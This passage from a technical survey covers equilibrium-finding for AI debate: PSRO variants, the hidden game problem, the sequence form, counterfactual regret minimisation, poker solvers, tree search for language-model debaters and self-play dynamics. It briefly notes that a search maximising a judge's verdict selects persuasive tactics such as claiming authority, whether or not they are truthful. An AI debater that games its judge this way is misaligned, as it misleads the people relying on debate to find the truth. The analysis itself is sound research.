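
Training against a different mixture of the opponent's candidates cannot rule out the bad cases if the mixture is computed from the small payoff table alone. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that for every rule that computes the mixture this way, there are games of any size N on which the method either never finds an equilibrium or has to add all N strategies first. This can happen even if an equilibrium uses only S strategies, for any odd S. A rule that used the whole game would then need at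 most S + 2 iterations, but nobody has that information in a large game.

The small game's equilibrium can also be a poor way to use the candidates already found. In rock-paper-scissors with only rock and paper on the lists, the equilibrium is to play paper, which has exploitability 1. Playing paper with probability 2/3 and rock with probability 1/3 has exploitability only 1/3, because scissors and paper each gain 1/3 against it. This is the lowest exploitability any mix of the two can achieve, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues call the *population exploitability* of the list. Their algorithm trains several possible additions, estimates the population exploitability of the list with each one added, and keeps the addition that makes it lowest. The estimates require training opponents against each enlarged list, so a round takes more computation than in ordinary PSRO.

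### A condition that guarantees success

*Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition under which growing lists of strategies always reach an approximate equilibrium, even in games with infinitely many strategies. If the game has only wins and losses, a finite *Littlestone dimension* is enough.

Suppose Bob has secretly fixed a statement. An observer who knows how the judge decides sees Alice's possible statements one at a time. For each one, the observer predicts whether it would beat Bob's, then learns the correct answer. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an ideal observer makes in the worst case. The dimension of the game is the larger of this number and the corresponding number with the players' roles reversed.

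The dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of N, because the observer can always predict the result that most of Bob's remaining statements would give, so each mistake rules out at least half of them. The number-picking game without the extra point roughly reaches this limit, with a dimension of about 1,000 for 2^1000 numbers. The dimension is lower if the judge treats many statements as equivalent. For example, with only 1,024 distinct arguments on each side, it is at most 10.

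In the algorithm of Assos and colleagues, the players take turns extending their lists. When it is Alice's turn, Bob runs Hedge on his current candidates and Alice answers each of his mixtures with a best response. She then adds these responses to her list. The same pairing built a short near-optimal list earlier, but Hedge now updates only one weight for each of Bob's candidates. If he has 30, about 680 best responses are enough for an accuracy of 0.05. The algorithm stops when neither player can improve the value of the small game by more than a chosen amount ε.

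The number of turns is at most about C^(d/ε²), where d is the dimension and C is an unspecified constant above 1. With ε = 0.05, the exponent is 400,000 for d = 1,000 and still 1,200 for d = 3. The theorem shows that the method finishes, but not in a practical amount of time. Assos and colleagues expect an exponential dependence on the dimension in the worst case, because of Hazan and Koren's lower bound.

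The theorem allows more error in the best responses than the guarantee for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader does. A best response can fall short of the optimum by ε on average against the opponent's mixture, and the result is still within order ε of equilibrium.

### The hidden game problem

Buzaglo and colleagues study a more specific structure, in which a small set of good statements always scores well and everything else always scores badly. Alice's payoff matrix has the form

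A = A₀ + ρA₁.

A₀(i, j) is 1 if statement i is in a set R of r good statements and 0 otherwise, whatever Bob's statement j is. The entries of A₁ can be any numbers between 0 and 1, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. A good statement therefore scores between 1 and 1 + ρ, and a bad one between 0 and ρ. Alice doesn't know which statements are in R.

For example, suppose rock, paper and scissors are the good statements among 2^1000 strings, and ρ is ½. A good move scores 1 for a loss, 1.25 for a tie and 1.5 for a win, while a meaningless string scores at most 0.5.

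A best response is always in R, because against any record of m statements by Bob, a good statement would have scored at least m in total and a bad one at most ρm, which is less. So every call to a pure oracle returns a good statement, though Alice may already have it.

The algorithm keeps a set S of candidates and works as follows:

1. Put one arbitrary statement in S.
2. For each candidate i, weight Bob's past statements by the probability with which Alice was playing i at the time. Ask the oracle for a best response to this weighted record, and add it to S.
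3. Whenever S grows, restart Blum and Mansour's low-swap-regret algorithm on the statements in S.
4. Use that algorithm to choose Alice's next statement.

Step 2 needs a separate query for each candidate because swap regret allows a separate replacement for each strategy.

Blum and Mansour's algorithm has swap regret of order √(Tr log r) on r statements. S can grow at most about r times, so the total regret across restarts is at most about r times larger, of order √(Tr³ log r). This bound doesn't depend on N. If each oracle call counts as one step, the work per round is polynomial in T and also independent of N.

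If we set the constant in the bound to 1, the number of rounds needed for an average swap regret of 0.05 is:

| Good statements, r | Rounds |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 12,000 |
| 10 | about 920,000 |
| 100 | about 1.8 billion |

With N = 2^1000, the best algorithms for unstructured games needed around 10^57 rounds for the same accuracy, so a small hidden set greatly reduces the number of rounds needed. An earlier result by Chen and colleagues for this situation includes a term ρT, so its guarantee on average swap regret never falls below ρ. The new bound works for any fixed ρ below 1.

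The full algorithm also runs Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader over all N statements and learns how much weight to give it. This keeps external regret at order √(T log N) even if there is no hidden set. Only this part needs a smooth oracle.

### Two gaps in the proof

Buzaglo and colleagues claim in the October 2025 version of their paper that S always lies inside R, but their proof covers only the statements that the oracle adds. The first statement is arbitrary and may well be gibberish. This does no real harm, because S then has at most r + 1 members, which leaves the order of the bound unchanged, and Alice soon stops using the bad statement, since every other candidate scores at least 1 − ρ more. She could also avoid the problem by starting with the oracle's answer to any made-up record, since that answer must be in R.

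A more serious gap comes from adding candidates only during the first log T rounds. In a game of a million rounds, that is about 20 rounds (with a base-2 logarithm). The proof adds up the regret between successive expansions but leaves out the period after the last one, which contains nearly the whole game.

In the rock, paper and scissors example, if Bob plays scissors for the first 20 rounds, every best response is rock, so S contains only rock and the starting statement. If he plays paper from then on, Alice's best response is scissors, but she can no longer add it to S. She scores at most 1 per round instead of 1.5, and her average swap regret stays near 0.5. In the full algorithm, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader would find scissors, but its guarantee covers only external regret.

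To fix this, we let S grow in any round where a best response falls outside it. At most r good statements can join S, so there are few restarts, and the same argument also covers the final period. Alice has to make up to r + 1 oracle calls per round, and she needs a limit on the size of S in case there is no hidden set.

### Whether every good argument beats every bad one

Buzaglo and colleagues give debate as an example of a setting where their assumption holds, though they acknowledge that it may be too restrictive in other settings. Taken literally, the assumption can't hold for both sides of a zero-sum debate. It implies that each player scores more when both make good statements than when both make bad ones, but in a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss.

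However, the proof also works under a weaker assumption than the model's. The oracle compares Alice's statements against the same record of Bob's play, so it is enough that, against each individual statement of Bob's, every good statement of Alice's scores more than every bad one. Both sides of a zero-sum debate can satisfy this condition.

Whether it is plausible depends on what R contains. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest using the set of all grammatically correct sentences. A sensible judge would probably prefer any relevant, coherent statement to gibberish, whatever the opponent said. But there are about 10^111 plausible English statements of 100 tokens, by the earlier estimate, and the bound is useless if r is anywhere near that size.

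If R contains only a few excellent arguments, r is small, but the condition is likely to fail. Suppose Alice can also answer "stay at home" in the holiday debate where Bob writes his objection in advance. If he writes "your passport will not arrive in time", Alice loses with "Bali" but wins with "stay at home", because the objection doesn't apply to staying at home. So R can't include "Bali" without also including "stay at home", even though staying at home may be the worst holiday of all.

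In general, if an argument in R has an effective rebuttal, R must also contain every weaker argument that the rebuttal doesn't affect. An argument with no effective rebuttal would avoid this problem, but an algorithm is hardly needed for a debate where one exists. Buzaglo and colleagues mention a possible extension in which the good set depends on the opponent's action, which would fit debate much better.

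### Sampling candidates from a language model

Systems that use language often get their candidates by sampling from a model instead of calling an oracle. The model generates a short list of moves for each player, a judge or a learned evaluator scores each combination, and the program computes an equilibrium of the resulting table. With 30 candidates per player, each decision takes 900 evaluations.

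Meta's Cicero (2022) used this kind of search in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then reveal their moves simultaneously. A model trained on human games proposed plausible board moves for each player. Cicero then computed an approximate equilibrium over these moves, with a penalty for straying too far from what a human would do. A language model wrote messages to fit the chosen moves.

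*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to answering questions. A generator receives a random instruction to give a correct or an incorrect answer and picks one from a list of candidates. A discriminator sees the answer and guesses the instruction. Both win if the guess is right, and the equilibrium ranks the candidate answers. Because the game is cooperative, it doesn't test whether an answer would hold up against an opponent looking for its weak points.

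*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp and colleagues, 2024) studies dialogue games in which each move is an instruction to a language model, such as the tone to adopt, and the model writes the words. A few instructions can cover many sentences. The paper also uses PSRO to add new instructions, such as "sycophantic". Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of additions can never explore all of language.

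More recent work has language models write whole strategies as code. Bachrach and colleagues (2025) combined code-writing models with self-play to refine strategies for games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) applies the approach to PSRO, using a language model to generate new policies that people can read.

### Moves that the model never samples

An equilibrium over sampled moves can't include a move that nobody sampled. If a model produces the winning rebuttal in 1% of its samples, 30 samples will miss it 74% of the time, and it takes about 300 to catch it with 95% probability. If the rebuttal appears once in a million samples, it takes about three million. The payoff table grows with the square of the number of candidates per side, so even 300 per side requires 90,000 evaluations for each choice.

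Missing an opponent's move is especially dangerous because it makes the result look better than it is. In the holiday debate where Bob writes his objection in advance, suppose the only objection Alice samples is "the other place is warmer". She concludes that Bali always wins. If Bob raises the passport instead, she always loses, whereas she would have broken even by choosing at random between Alaska and Bali. Missing one of her own moves can hurt her just as much, but it doesn't lead her to expect more than she will get.

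In either case, the small game looks balanced because neither player can do better than its equilibrium by switching to another move on the list. Double oracle would catch the mistake by searching for a best response outside the list. Someone who has only sampled moves can run a similar check by training a new opponent against the chosen strategy, as in PSRO, but the strategy may still be unsafe even if that opponent fails to exploit it.

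Sampling works better the more closely the model resembles an optimal player. Suppose the model gives every statement at least 1/M of the probability that some optimal strategy gives it. Rejection sampling, a standard technique, can then turn an average of M samples from the model into one sample from the optimal strategy. So about M × 139,000 samples contain a list that is within 0.05 of optimal when N is 2^1000, or about 14 million samples if M = 100. The theorem guarantees nothing for 30 samples, though 30 may be enough in an easy game. Nobody can measure M without already knowing an optimal strategy. It could be enormous if some odd phrase sways the judge, because a model trained on ordinary text would almost never write it.

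## Solving the game tree instead of the strategy matrix

Hedge weights complete plans, the linear program lists them, and double oracle searches for them. In a sequential game this wastes a lot of work, because the result of each play appears many times in the strategy matrix. Algorithms that work on the game tree deal with each play once.

### Backward induction

In the earlier four-turn debate, the speaker at each turn chooses between two statements, which we can call 0 and 1. In the play 1011, A opens with 1, B replies 0, A follows with 1 and B closes with 1. The table gives the judge's probability of voting for A after each play. A wants this probability to be high and B wants it to be low.

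| Opening and reply | A follows up with 0; B closes with 0 / 1 | A follows up with 1; B closes with 0 / 1 | Results if B closes well | A's better follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 1, for 0.5 |
| 01 | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0, for 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0, for 0.6 |
| 11 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.55 | 0.5 / 0.55 | 1, for 0.55 |

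We work backward from the last move. B closes with whichever statement gives the lower number, which settles eight decision points. A can predict this, so A picks the better follow-up in each row, which settles four more. B's first reply is now a choice between two rows. If A opened with 0, B chooses 0.3 over 0.5, and if A opened with 1, B chooses 0.55 over 0.6. A therefore opens with 1, and the value of the debate to A is 0.55.

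This method is *backward induction*. It visits 15 decision points and uses 16 verdicts, whereas the strategy matrix has 32 × 1,024 cells. It also gives each side a complete plan, including what to do after a mistake. For example, if B wrongly replies 0 to A's opening 1, A plays 0 next and gets at least 0.6.

Seven of the sixteen verdicts are enough to prove that the value is 0.55. Four show that A's plan earns at least 0.55 whatever B does, and four show that B's plan keeps A to at most 0.55. The play 1111 is in both groups. *Alpha-beta pruning*, a standard technique in chess programs, skips plays that can't affect the result. With b possible statements per turn and an even number of turns n, it needs at best 2b^(n/2) − 1 of the b^n verdicts, and it gets close to that only if it tries the best statements first.

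### Hidden information and the sequence form

Backward induction doesn't work when a decision point covers several positions. In the holiday debate where Bob writes his objection in advance, "warmer" is the better objection if Alice says "Alaska", and "passport" is better if she says "Bali". Which one he should write depends on how likely she is to give each answer, which depends on what she expects him to write, so we can't settle Bob's decision before Alice's.

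A linear program can solve for all the decisions at once, but its unknowns can't be the probabilities in each player's policy. The chance that A opens with 1 and then follows up with 0 would then be a product of two unknowns, and a linear program can't contain such products.

The *sequence form* avoids this by using one unknown for each sequence of a player's own moves. *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* (von Stengel) defines this unknown as the product of the probabilities of the moves in the sequence. Suppose A opens with 1 with probability 0.6 and, if B replies 0, then plays 0 with probability 0.5. The unknown is 0.6 for the opening and 0.3 for the two-move sequence. To recover the policy, we divide 0.3 by 0.6, which gives the probability of A's second move.

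For A in the four-turn debate, the weights have to meet these conditions:

- the empty sequence has weight 1;
- the weights of the two openings add up to 1;
- for each opening and each reply by B, the weights of A's two possible follow-ups add up to the weight of the opening.

A has 11 weights, one for each of the two moves at each of its five decision points and one for the empty sequence. B has 21. A has 32 pure strategies and B has 1,024. Each play adds one term to the expected payoff, and that term is the verdict multiplied by one of A's weights and one of B's.

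To find a minimax strategy, the program must also account for how well the opponent could respond. It includes one more unknown for each of the opponent's decision points, which represents the most that the opponent can still earn from there on. This unknown must be at least as large as the opponent's payoff from each available move, including the unknowns at the decision points that follow. These conditions are backward induction written as inequalities. The program solves them together with the conditions on the player's own weights, so it finds the strategy and the best response to it at the same time.

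The whole program grows in proportion to the game tree. Romanovskii found this formulation in the early 1960s, and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed it into a standard method in the 1990s. Von Stengel cites a simplified form of poker with 13 information sets and 8,192 pure strategies, for which 27 weights are enough. The method requires *perfect recall*, meaning players never forget their own earlier moves. A debater who can reread the transcript meets this requirement.

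### Counterfactual regret minimization

For poker, a linear program the size of the game tree is still too big for most solvers. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced *counterfactual regret minimization*, or CFR, which runs a small no-regret algorithm at each decision point instead of solving one central program.

The difficulty is to decide what payoff each small algorithm should learn from. CFR uses the *counterfactual value* of a move, which is the product of two numbers:

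- the probability that the opponent's moves, and any chance events, allow the game to reach this decision point;
- the player's expected payoff after making the move there and following the current policy from then on.

The calculation leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier moves, as if the player had been trying to reach this point. If A rarely opens with 1, A must still learn how to follow up that opening. Otherwise, A could never find out that the opening is good.

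*Regret matching* chooses the moves at each decision point. For each move, it keeps a running total of how much more that move would have earned than the player's actual mixture. It then plays each move with probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it plays every move with equal probability.

For example, the totals so far at A's decision point after the opening 1 and the reply 1 might be 0.3 for statement 0 and 0.1 for statement 1, so A plays them with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. In the next round, B replies to the opening 1 with 1 in 40% of cases and always closes well. From the table, statement 0 then earns 0.5, statement 1 earns 0.55, and A's mixture earns 0.5125.

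| | Total before | Payoff minus A's average | Multiplied by 0.4 | Total after | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 0 | 0.3 | −0.0125 | −0.005 | 0.295 | 72% |
| Statement 1 | 0.1 | +0.0375 | +0.015 | 0.115 | 28% |

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that these local regrets control the regret of the whole strategy. Write R for a player's average external regret, measured against every complete plan, and r(I) for the average counterfactual regret at decision point I, measured against the best single move there. Then

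R ≤ the sum over all I of max(r(I), 0).

This is because the difference in payoff between any fixed plan and A's play equals a weighted sum of local differences, one for each decision point. Each weight is the probability that the plan's moves lead to that point, so it lies between 0 and 1. No local difference can exceed r(I), because r(I) already allows for the best single move. Replacing negative terms with zero and the weights with 1 cannot decrease the sum.

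If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a player has D decision points with at most m moves at each, regret matching keeps the player's average regret R below D√(m/T) after T rounds. For A in the four-turn debate, this guarantees an average regret below 0.05 after 20,000 rounds.

As with Hedge, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues show how to compute the average without storing every past policy. At each decision point, they weight each round's move probabilities by how likely the player's own moves were to lead there in that round. This amounts to averaging the sequence weights, so it avoids the error of averaging the probabilities separately at each position.

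### Running Hedge on the tree

CFR's bound is rather loose. Hedge on A's eight reduced strategies needs only (ln N)/(2e²) rounds, about 420 here, to guarantee the same average regret. CFR's bound adds up the worst case at every decision point, though no single opponent could produce all of them. Farina and colleagues show that an algorithm can match Hedge's small number of rounds while keeping the computation per round proportional to the size of the tree.

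The total past payoff of a plan is a sum of contributions from the moves in it. Hedge's weight for the plan is an exponential of that total, so it is a product with one factor per move. In the four-turn debate, let a and b be the factors for A's two follow-ups after the opening 0 and the reply 0, and c and d those after the opening 0 and the reply 1. Let p, q, r and s be the corresponding factors after the opening 1. (The openings need no factors of their own, since no debate ends there.) The total weight of A's eight reduced strategies is

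(a + b)(c + d) + (p + q)(r + s).

Multiplying this out gives eight products, one per strategy, but the factored form is enough to compute A's move probabilities. A opens with 0 with probability (a + b)(c + d) divided by the total. If B then replies 0, A follows up with 0 with probability a/(a + b). Hedge would produce exactly the same probabilities by weighting all eight strategies separately.

The saving is small here but grows with the tree. In the eight-turn debate, B has about 1.07 billion reduced strategies, but their total weight can be computed from at most 340 factors. The same recursion works at any depth. At each decision point, it multiplies each move's factor by the totals for the decision points that can follow that move, then adds the results.

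The reduction therefore makes it practical to run matrix algorithms on sequential games, which Farina and colleagues point out most researchers had considered impractical. They add that any future result about this family of algorithms will carry over to sequential games. One existing result that carries over is for a variant that anticipates the next payoffs. In zero-sum games, its current strategies approach equilibrium with suitable learning rates, so the players don't have to average them. However, Farina and colleagues report that CFR, which has a weaker bound, performs best in practice in most games.

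### What the tree costs in a debate

All of these methods take time proportional to the size of the tree, which grows exponentially with the length of the game. If Alice makes one 1,000-bit statement in a debate and Bob replies with another, Bob has K^K plans, where K = 2^1000, but the tree has only K² plays. The matrix also has K² cells when neither side hears the other, so letting Bob hear Alice first adds no computation when the game is solved on the tree.

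But K² is about 10^602, and each further exchange multiplies the number of plays by 10^602. Even perfect pruning would leave about 2 × 10^301 verdicts in the first exchange, so a debater has to leave out nearly all of the tree. Poker programs were the first to do this on a large scale in games with hidden information.

### Sampling plays and grouping positions

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with four betting rounds and fixed bet sizes. The game has about 9.17 × 10^17 states and 3.19 × 10^14 information sets.

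They first grouped similar hands, measuring similarity by the expected square of the player's chance of winning once all the cards are out. Squaring raises the score of hands whose prospects are uncertain, since the player will later know better whether to bet. Using ten groups per betting round reduced the game to 1.65 × 10^12 states and 57.3 million information sets.

In each round of CFR, the program dealt one sequence of cards at random and updated only the 6,378 decision points that those cards could lead to. After 200 million rounds, it had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet the exploitability of its strategy was already below 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand. After two billion rounds, which took less than two weeks on four processors, exploitability was 2.2 thousandths, compared with the 750 thousandths that a player loses by folding every hand.

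These figures are for the game with grouped hands, and an opponent who distinguishes hands within a group may win more. Computing exploitability in the full game was infeasible in 2007. Sampled candidates have the same problem.

In 2015, Bowling and co-authors nearly solved limit hold'em without grouping the cards, leaving an error too small for anyone to expect to detect in a lifetime of play. By 2019, programs built on CFR had also beaten professionals at two-player and six-player no-limit poker. Rudolph and colleagues note that many researchers still regard CFR as the gold standard for games small enough that a program can store a table of their decision points.

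Sampling is much less effective in a debate. Poker has few possible bets and branches mostly because of the cards, which come up with known probabilities, whereas a debate branches because of what the players say, so the algorithm would have to sample the players' own moves. A play drawn from the current policies seldom contains any particular unlikely move, so sampled CFR corrects for this by dividing the result by the probability of the player's own moves up to that point. By the earlier estimate, a typical statement of 100 tokens has a probability of around 10^−111, so the corrected result is of order 10^111 but hardly ever comes up. Rudolph and colleagues attribute the trouble neural networks have learning from sampled CFR in long games to this kind of noise.

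A later method avoids the division, but it has to gather data by choosing moves uniformly at random, so in a debate nearly all of its data would be gibberish.

### Looking a few moves ahead

Chess programs look some moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions where the search stops. They have never searched from the opening to the end of the game. In the four-turn debate, A could stop searching after two statements and estimate the values of positions 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the estimates equal the true values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.55, A again opens with 1.

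Taking a maximum or a minimum never enlarges an error. So if every estimate is within e of the true value, the value computed at the top is also within e, and the move chosen this way is within 2e of the best one. This works in a game of perfect information because a position's value depends only on what can still happen, not on how the players got there or what they would have done elsewhere.

Hidden information removes this guarantee. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, Alice writes down her move first and Bob chooses without seeing it. At equilibrium, the positions after she writes "rock", "paper" or "scissors" are each worth 0 to her. If Alice looks one move ahead using these correct values, all three moves seem equally good, and she may decide to play rock every time. But "rock" is worth 0 only as long as Bob considers all three moves equally likely, and if he knows she always plays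 it, he can win every time by playing paper.

The remedy is to estimate values for *beliefs* (probabilities over the hidden facts) instead of single positions. If Alice plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and Bob knows these probabilities, her expected payoff is the smallest of p − s, s − r and r − p. This is −1 if she always plays rock and 0 if she mixes evenly. She finds the right strategy by searching over probabilities instead of moves.

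DeepStack (2017) applied this idea to poker. ReBeL, which Noam Brown and co-authors at Facebook published in 2020, learns the estimates by self-play. Its neural network takes in the public state of the game and the probabilities of each player's possible hands, and ReBeL uses CFR to choose moves within the search. Student of Games, by Schmid and co-authors (2023), uses one algorithm of this kind to play chess, Go, poker and the hidden-movement board game Scotland Yard. In poker, the beliefs about hands are compact because a player holds one of at most 1,326 pairs of cards.

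More recent work tries to make the search faster. Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization*, point out that a program has limited time for each decision and that a neural network is slow to evaluate positions at the edge of the search. They train another network in advance to speed up regret minimization on the kind of position the program will face. On endgames from the last betting round of poker, this method reached lower exploitability than the standard variants of CFR in the same number of iterations. Unlike CFR, the network combines information from all decision points at once. In one version, it only supplies predictions to an algorithm that converges even if they are wrong, though bad predictions slow it down.

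Ordinary look-ahead is sound for a debate with an open transcript, because the search doesn't have to track beliefs about hidden information. It is also sound if the debaters make simultaneous statements that everyone then reads, provided the search stops only at the end of a round. Within a round, the search solves a small matrix whose entries are the estimated values of what follows. If each debater holds private evidence, however, the beliefs have to cover every document the other side might have, and there is no short list of these like the list of 1,326 possible hands in poker.

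### Tree search for language models that debate

Actual debates are short. In the prompts of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, the debaters argue for three rounds and then a judge picks the winner. If they take turns, that makes six statements. A language model could propose a few candidates for each of them:

| Candidates per statement | Complete debates | Verdicts needed with perfect pruning |
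|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,625 | 249 |
| 30 | 729 million | 53,999 |

Searching with five candidates is practical with an AI judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) determines the winner by comparing the judge model's probabilities for the two answers, and a search could use such a probability as the result of a play. With a human judge who takes five minutes per debate, 249 verdicts would take about 21 hours for a single question. A search with a human judge would therefore need a model that predicts the judge's verdicts, as would any search that stops before the debate ends.

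Both limits come with risks. A short list of candidates may leave out the winning rebuttal, and in a tree search this can happen at every turn. The search also amplifies errors in the predicted verdict, because it selects the statements that look best, and these tend to be overrated. Suppose 30 statements are equally good and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The statement that looks best will then typically seem about 0.2 better than it is. The guarantee above requires errors to be small for every position the search considers, including odd ones unlike any in the predictor's training data.

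With a perfect prediction, the debater knows only what will persuade the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* includes a series of strategy prompts that evolved through competition between debaters. The later ones begin by instructing the debater to establish itself as the leading authority on the topic. A search that maximises the judge's probability will select such tactics wherever they work.

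*Monte Carlo tree search* offers a way to spend a limited budget unevenly. *GLIDE* (2026) describes its use with language models as a cycle of four steps:

1. Follow the tree from the start, choosing moves that have done well or that the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new position.
3. Estimate its value by playing on to the end, or with a learned estimate where that would be too expensive.
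4. Update the averages of all the positions along the path.

The search finds the best move in the limit if it tries every move infinitely often, but this guarantee doesn't help in practice when there are 2^1000 possible statements. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) searches over far fewer options by choosing which of several language models should write the reply at each turn of a conversation. A simulated user responds until the conversation ends. A debater could similarly search over types of argument and leave the wording to a model. However, the simulated user isn't trying to make the system fail, so this work doesn't show that the approach works against an opponent.

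### Looking ahead through arguments

*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents TreeDebater, a system for competitive debates in which the side that changes more of the audience's votes wins. Before the debate, TreeDebater builds a tree for each claim it might make. The children of a claim are possible objections, their children are answers to those objections, and so on. A language model writes the arguments, and two scoring models estimate how strongly each argument attacks the one before it and supports its own side's previous argument.

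The system then works upwards from the bottom of the tree. An argument's strength at depth k is

its own score − γ × the greatest strength, at depth k − 1, of any reply to it,

where γ is a discount factor that allows for the possibility that the opponent won't respond.

Suppose a claim scores 0.8 and γ is 0.5. One objection to the claim scores 0.6, and its best answer scores 0.5. Another objection scores 0.4, and its best answer scores 0. With one step of lookahead, the first objection is the greater threat, and the claim's strength is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. With two steps, the first objection's strength falls to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, while the second's stays at 0.4. The second objection is now the greater threat, and the claim's strength rises to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

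During the debate, TreeDebater sets the depth according to the number of rounds left. A second tree records which claims each side has made and attacked. The system uses this tree to list possible actions, such as reinforcing a claim or rebutting an attack, and looks up the material it has prepared for each.

Human evaluators compared TreeDebater with an earlier system, Agent4Debate, with both running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They preferred TreeDebater 1.5 times as often as Agent4Debate when comparing single speeches and 3.5 times as often when comparing whole debates. This is encouraging for planning in debate, but TreeDebater also revises its speeches with a simulated audience and controls their length with a speech timer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead. The strength score combines the estimated force of individual arguments and isn't a prediction of the audience's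 vote, so it isn't a value in the sense of backward induction. Since these debates have no correct answer, the evaluators' preference also doesn't show that TreeDebater is more truthful.

TreeDebater suggests how grouping might work in debate. Whole transcripts almost never recur, but the same objection can come up in different words, at different points and in many debates, and one prepared answer may serve for all of them. As with the groups of poker hands, this works only if the differences that the grouping ignores don't matter. They do matter if, for example, an answer that was good in one debate contradicts something the debater has said in another.

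CFR's tables are useless for natural-language debate without some form of grouping. Regret matching improves a policy by returning to the same decision point many times, and debates seldom repeat one after the opening statement. Rudolph and colleagues draw the same distinction between small games, where success depends on precise play at a few recurring positions, and large games, where it depends on reasonably strong play at a vast number of positions the learner has never visited. A debater faces the large-game problem from its first reply onwards, so what it learns from one transcript has to improve its play in others.

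## Learning a policy by self-play

Neural networks can learn this way because a network computes all its move probabilities from one set of parameters instead of storing them in a table. An update that improves its reply to one transcript also changes its replies to similar transcripts, including ones it has never seen. Rudolph and colleagues trained networks with about half a million weights between their hidden layers to play games with 6 to 27 million information sets.

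In exchange, we lose any guarantee about how exploitable the learned policy will be. The proof for counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) assumes that the probabilities at each decision point can be adjusted independently, but in a network, an update that improves play in one position may worsen it in another. The payoffs are also noisy estimates from sampled games, and training can stall at a policy that no small change improves.

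The usual training method is a *policy gradient*. The network plays a batch of games against itself, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters so that moves that turned out better than expected become more likely. The computation per game depends on the length of the game, not on the size of the game tree.

### Why plain self-play can go in circles

Suppose a policy plays rock-paper-scissors against itself, starting with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Each update uses Hedge's rule with a learning rate of 1. It multiplies each move's probability by exp(the move's payoff against the current policy), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1.

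| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.607 | 0.182 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.755 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.869 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.80 |

The policy starts by playing rock too often, so paper wins more often and becomes more common. The same then happens with scissors, and then with rock again. Each swing is larger than the last.

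More training doesn't help. The product of the three probabilities is largest at equilibrium, where it is 1/27. The three payoffs add up to zero, so the exponential factors cancel in the product, and each update divides it by the cube of the rescaling factor. That factor is the average of exp(payoff) under the policy. A policy's average payoff against itself is zero, so the factor is above 1 unless every payoff is zero. The product therefore falls with every update, and the policy moves away from equilibrium unless it started there. Smaller steps slow this movement but don't reverse it.

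Rudolph and colleagues note that policy gradients generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in games with hidden information. This happens because the two learners keep adapting to each other. Sychrovský and colleagues point out that following the gradient does work against an opponent who always plays a best response. Some other learning methods can't randomise at all, so in rock-paper-scissors they always end up with a maximally exploitable policy.

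A debate with an open transcript has an optimal strategy that doesn't randomise, so this reason for cycling doesn't apply. It does apply when debaters choose their answers simultaneously. Even with an open transcript, the strengths of imperfect debaters could be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

### Averaging over past policies

In the run above, the last policy has exploitability 0.80. The average of all fifteen policies, including the starting one, is about (0.37, 0.27, 0.36) and has exploitability of only 0.08. The earlier theorem about low regret applies only to the average.

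In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average of the earlier ones. This average is harder to define when the policies are neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. Storing every past network and picking one at random at the start of each game avoids this problem, but the number of stored networks keeps growing.

*Neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP), which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, avoids this problem by using two networks per player. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning. The other learns to imitate the moves the first has made throughout training, so it approximates the average policy. In the default settings Rudolph and colleagues used, a player follows the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the imitating network otherwise.

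Fictitious play can be slow even with full tables and exact best responses. When Rudolph and colleagues ran it this way for 512 iterations, its exploitability in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe was still 0.29, compared with 0.016 for CFR and 0.0004 for a refined version of CFR.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Regularisation is the other remedy. It damps the updates so that the current policy itself settles down, and no averaging is needed. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced a method of this kind called *magnetic mirror descent*. At each decision point, the new policy π is the one that maximises

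(expected payoff of π) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π<sub>t</sub>).

KL(π, ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from ρ. It is the average, under π, of the logarithm of π's probability divided by ρ's, and it is zero only if the two are the same. The three terms do different jobs:

- The *payoff term* favours moves that do well against the current opponent.
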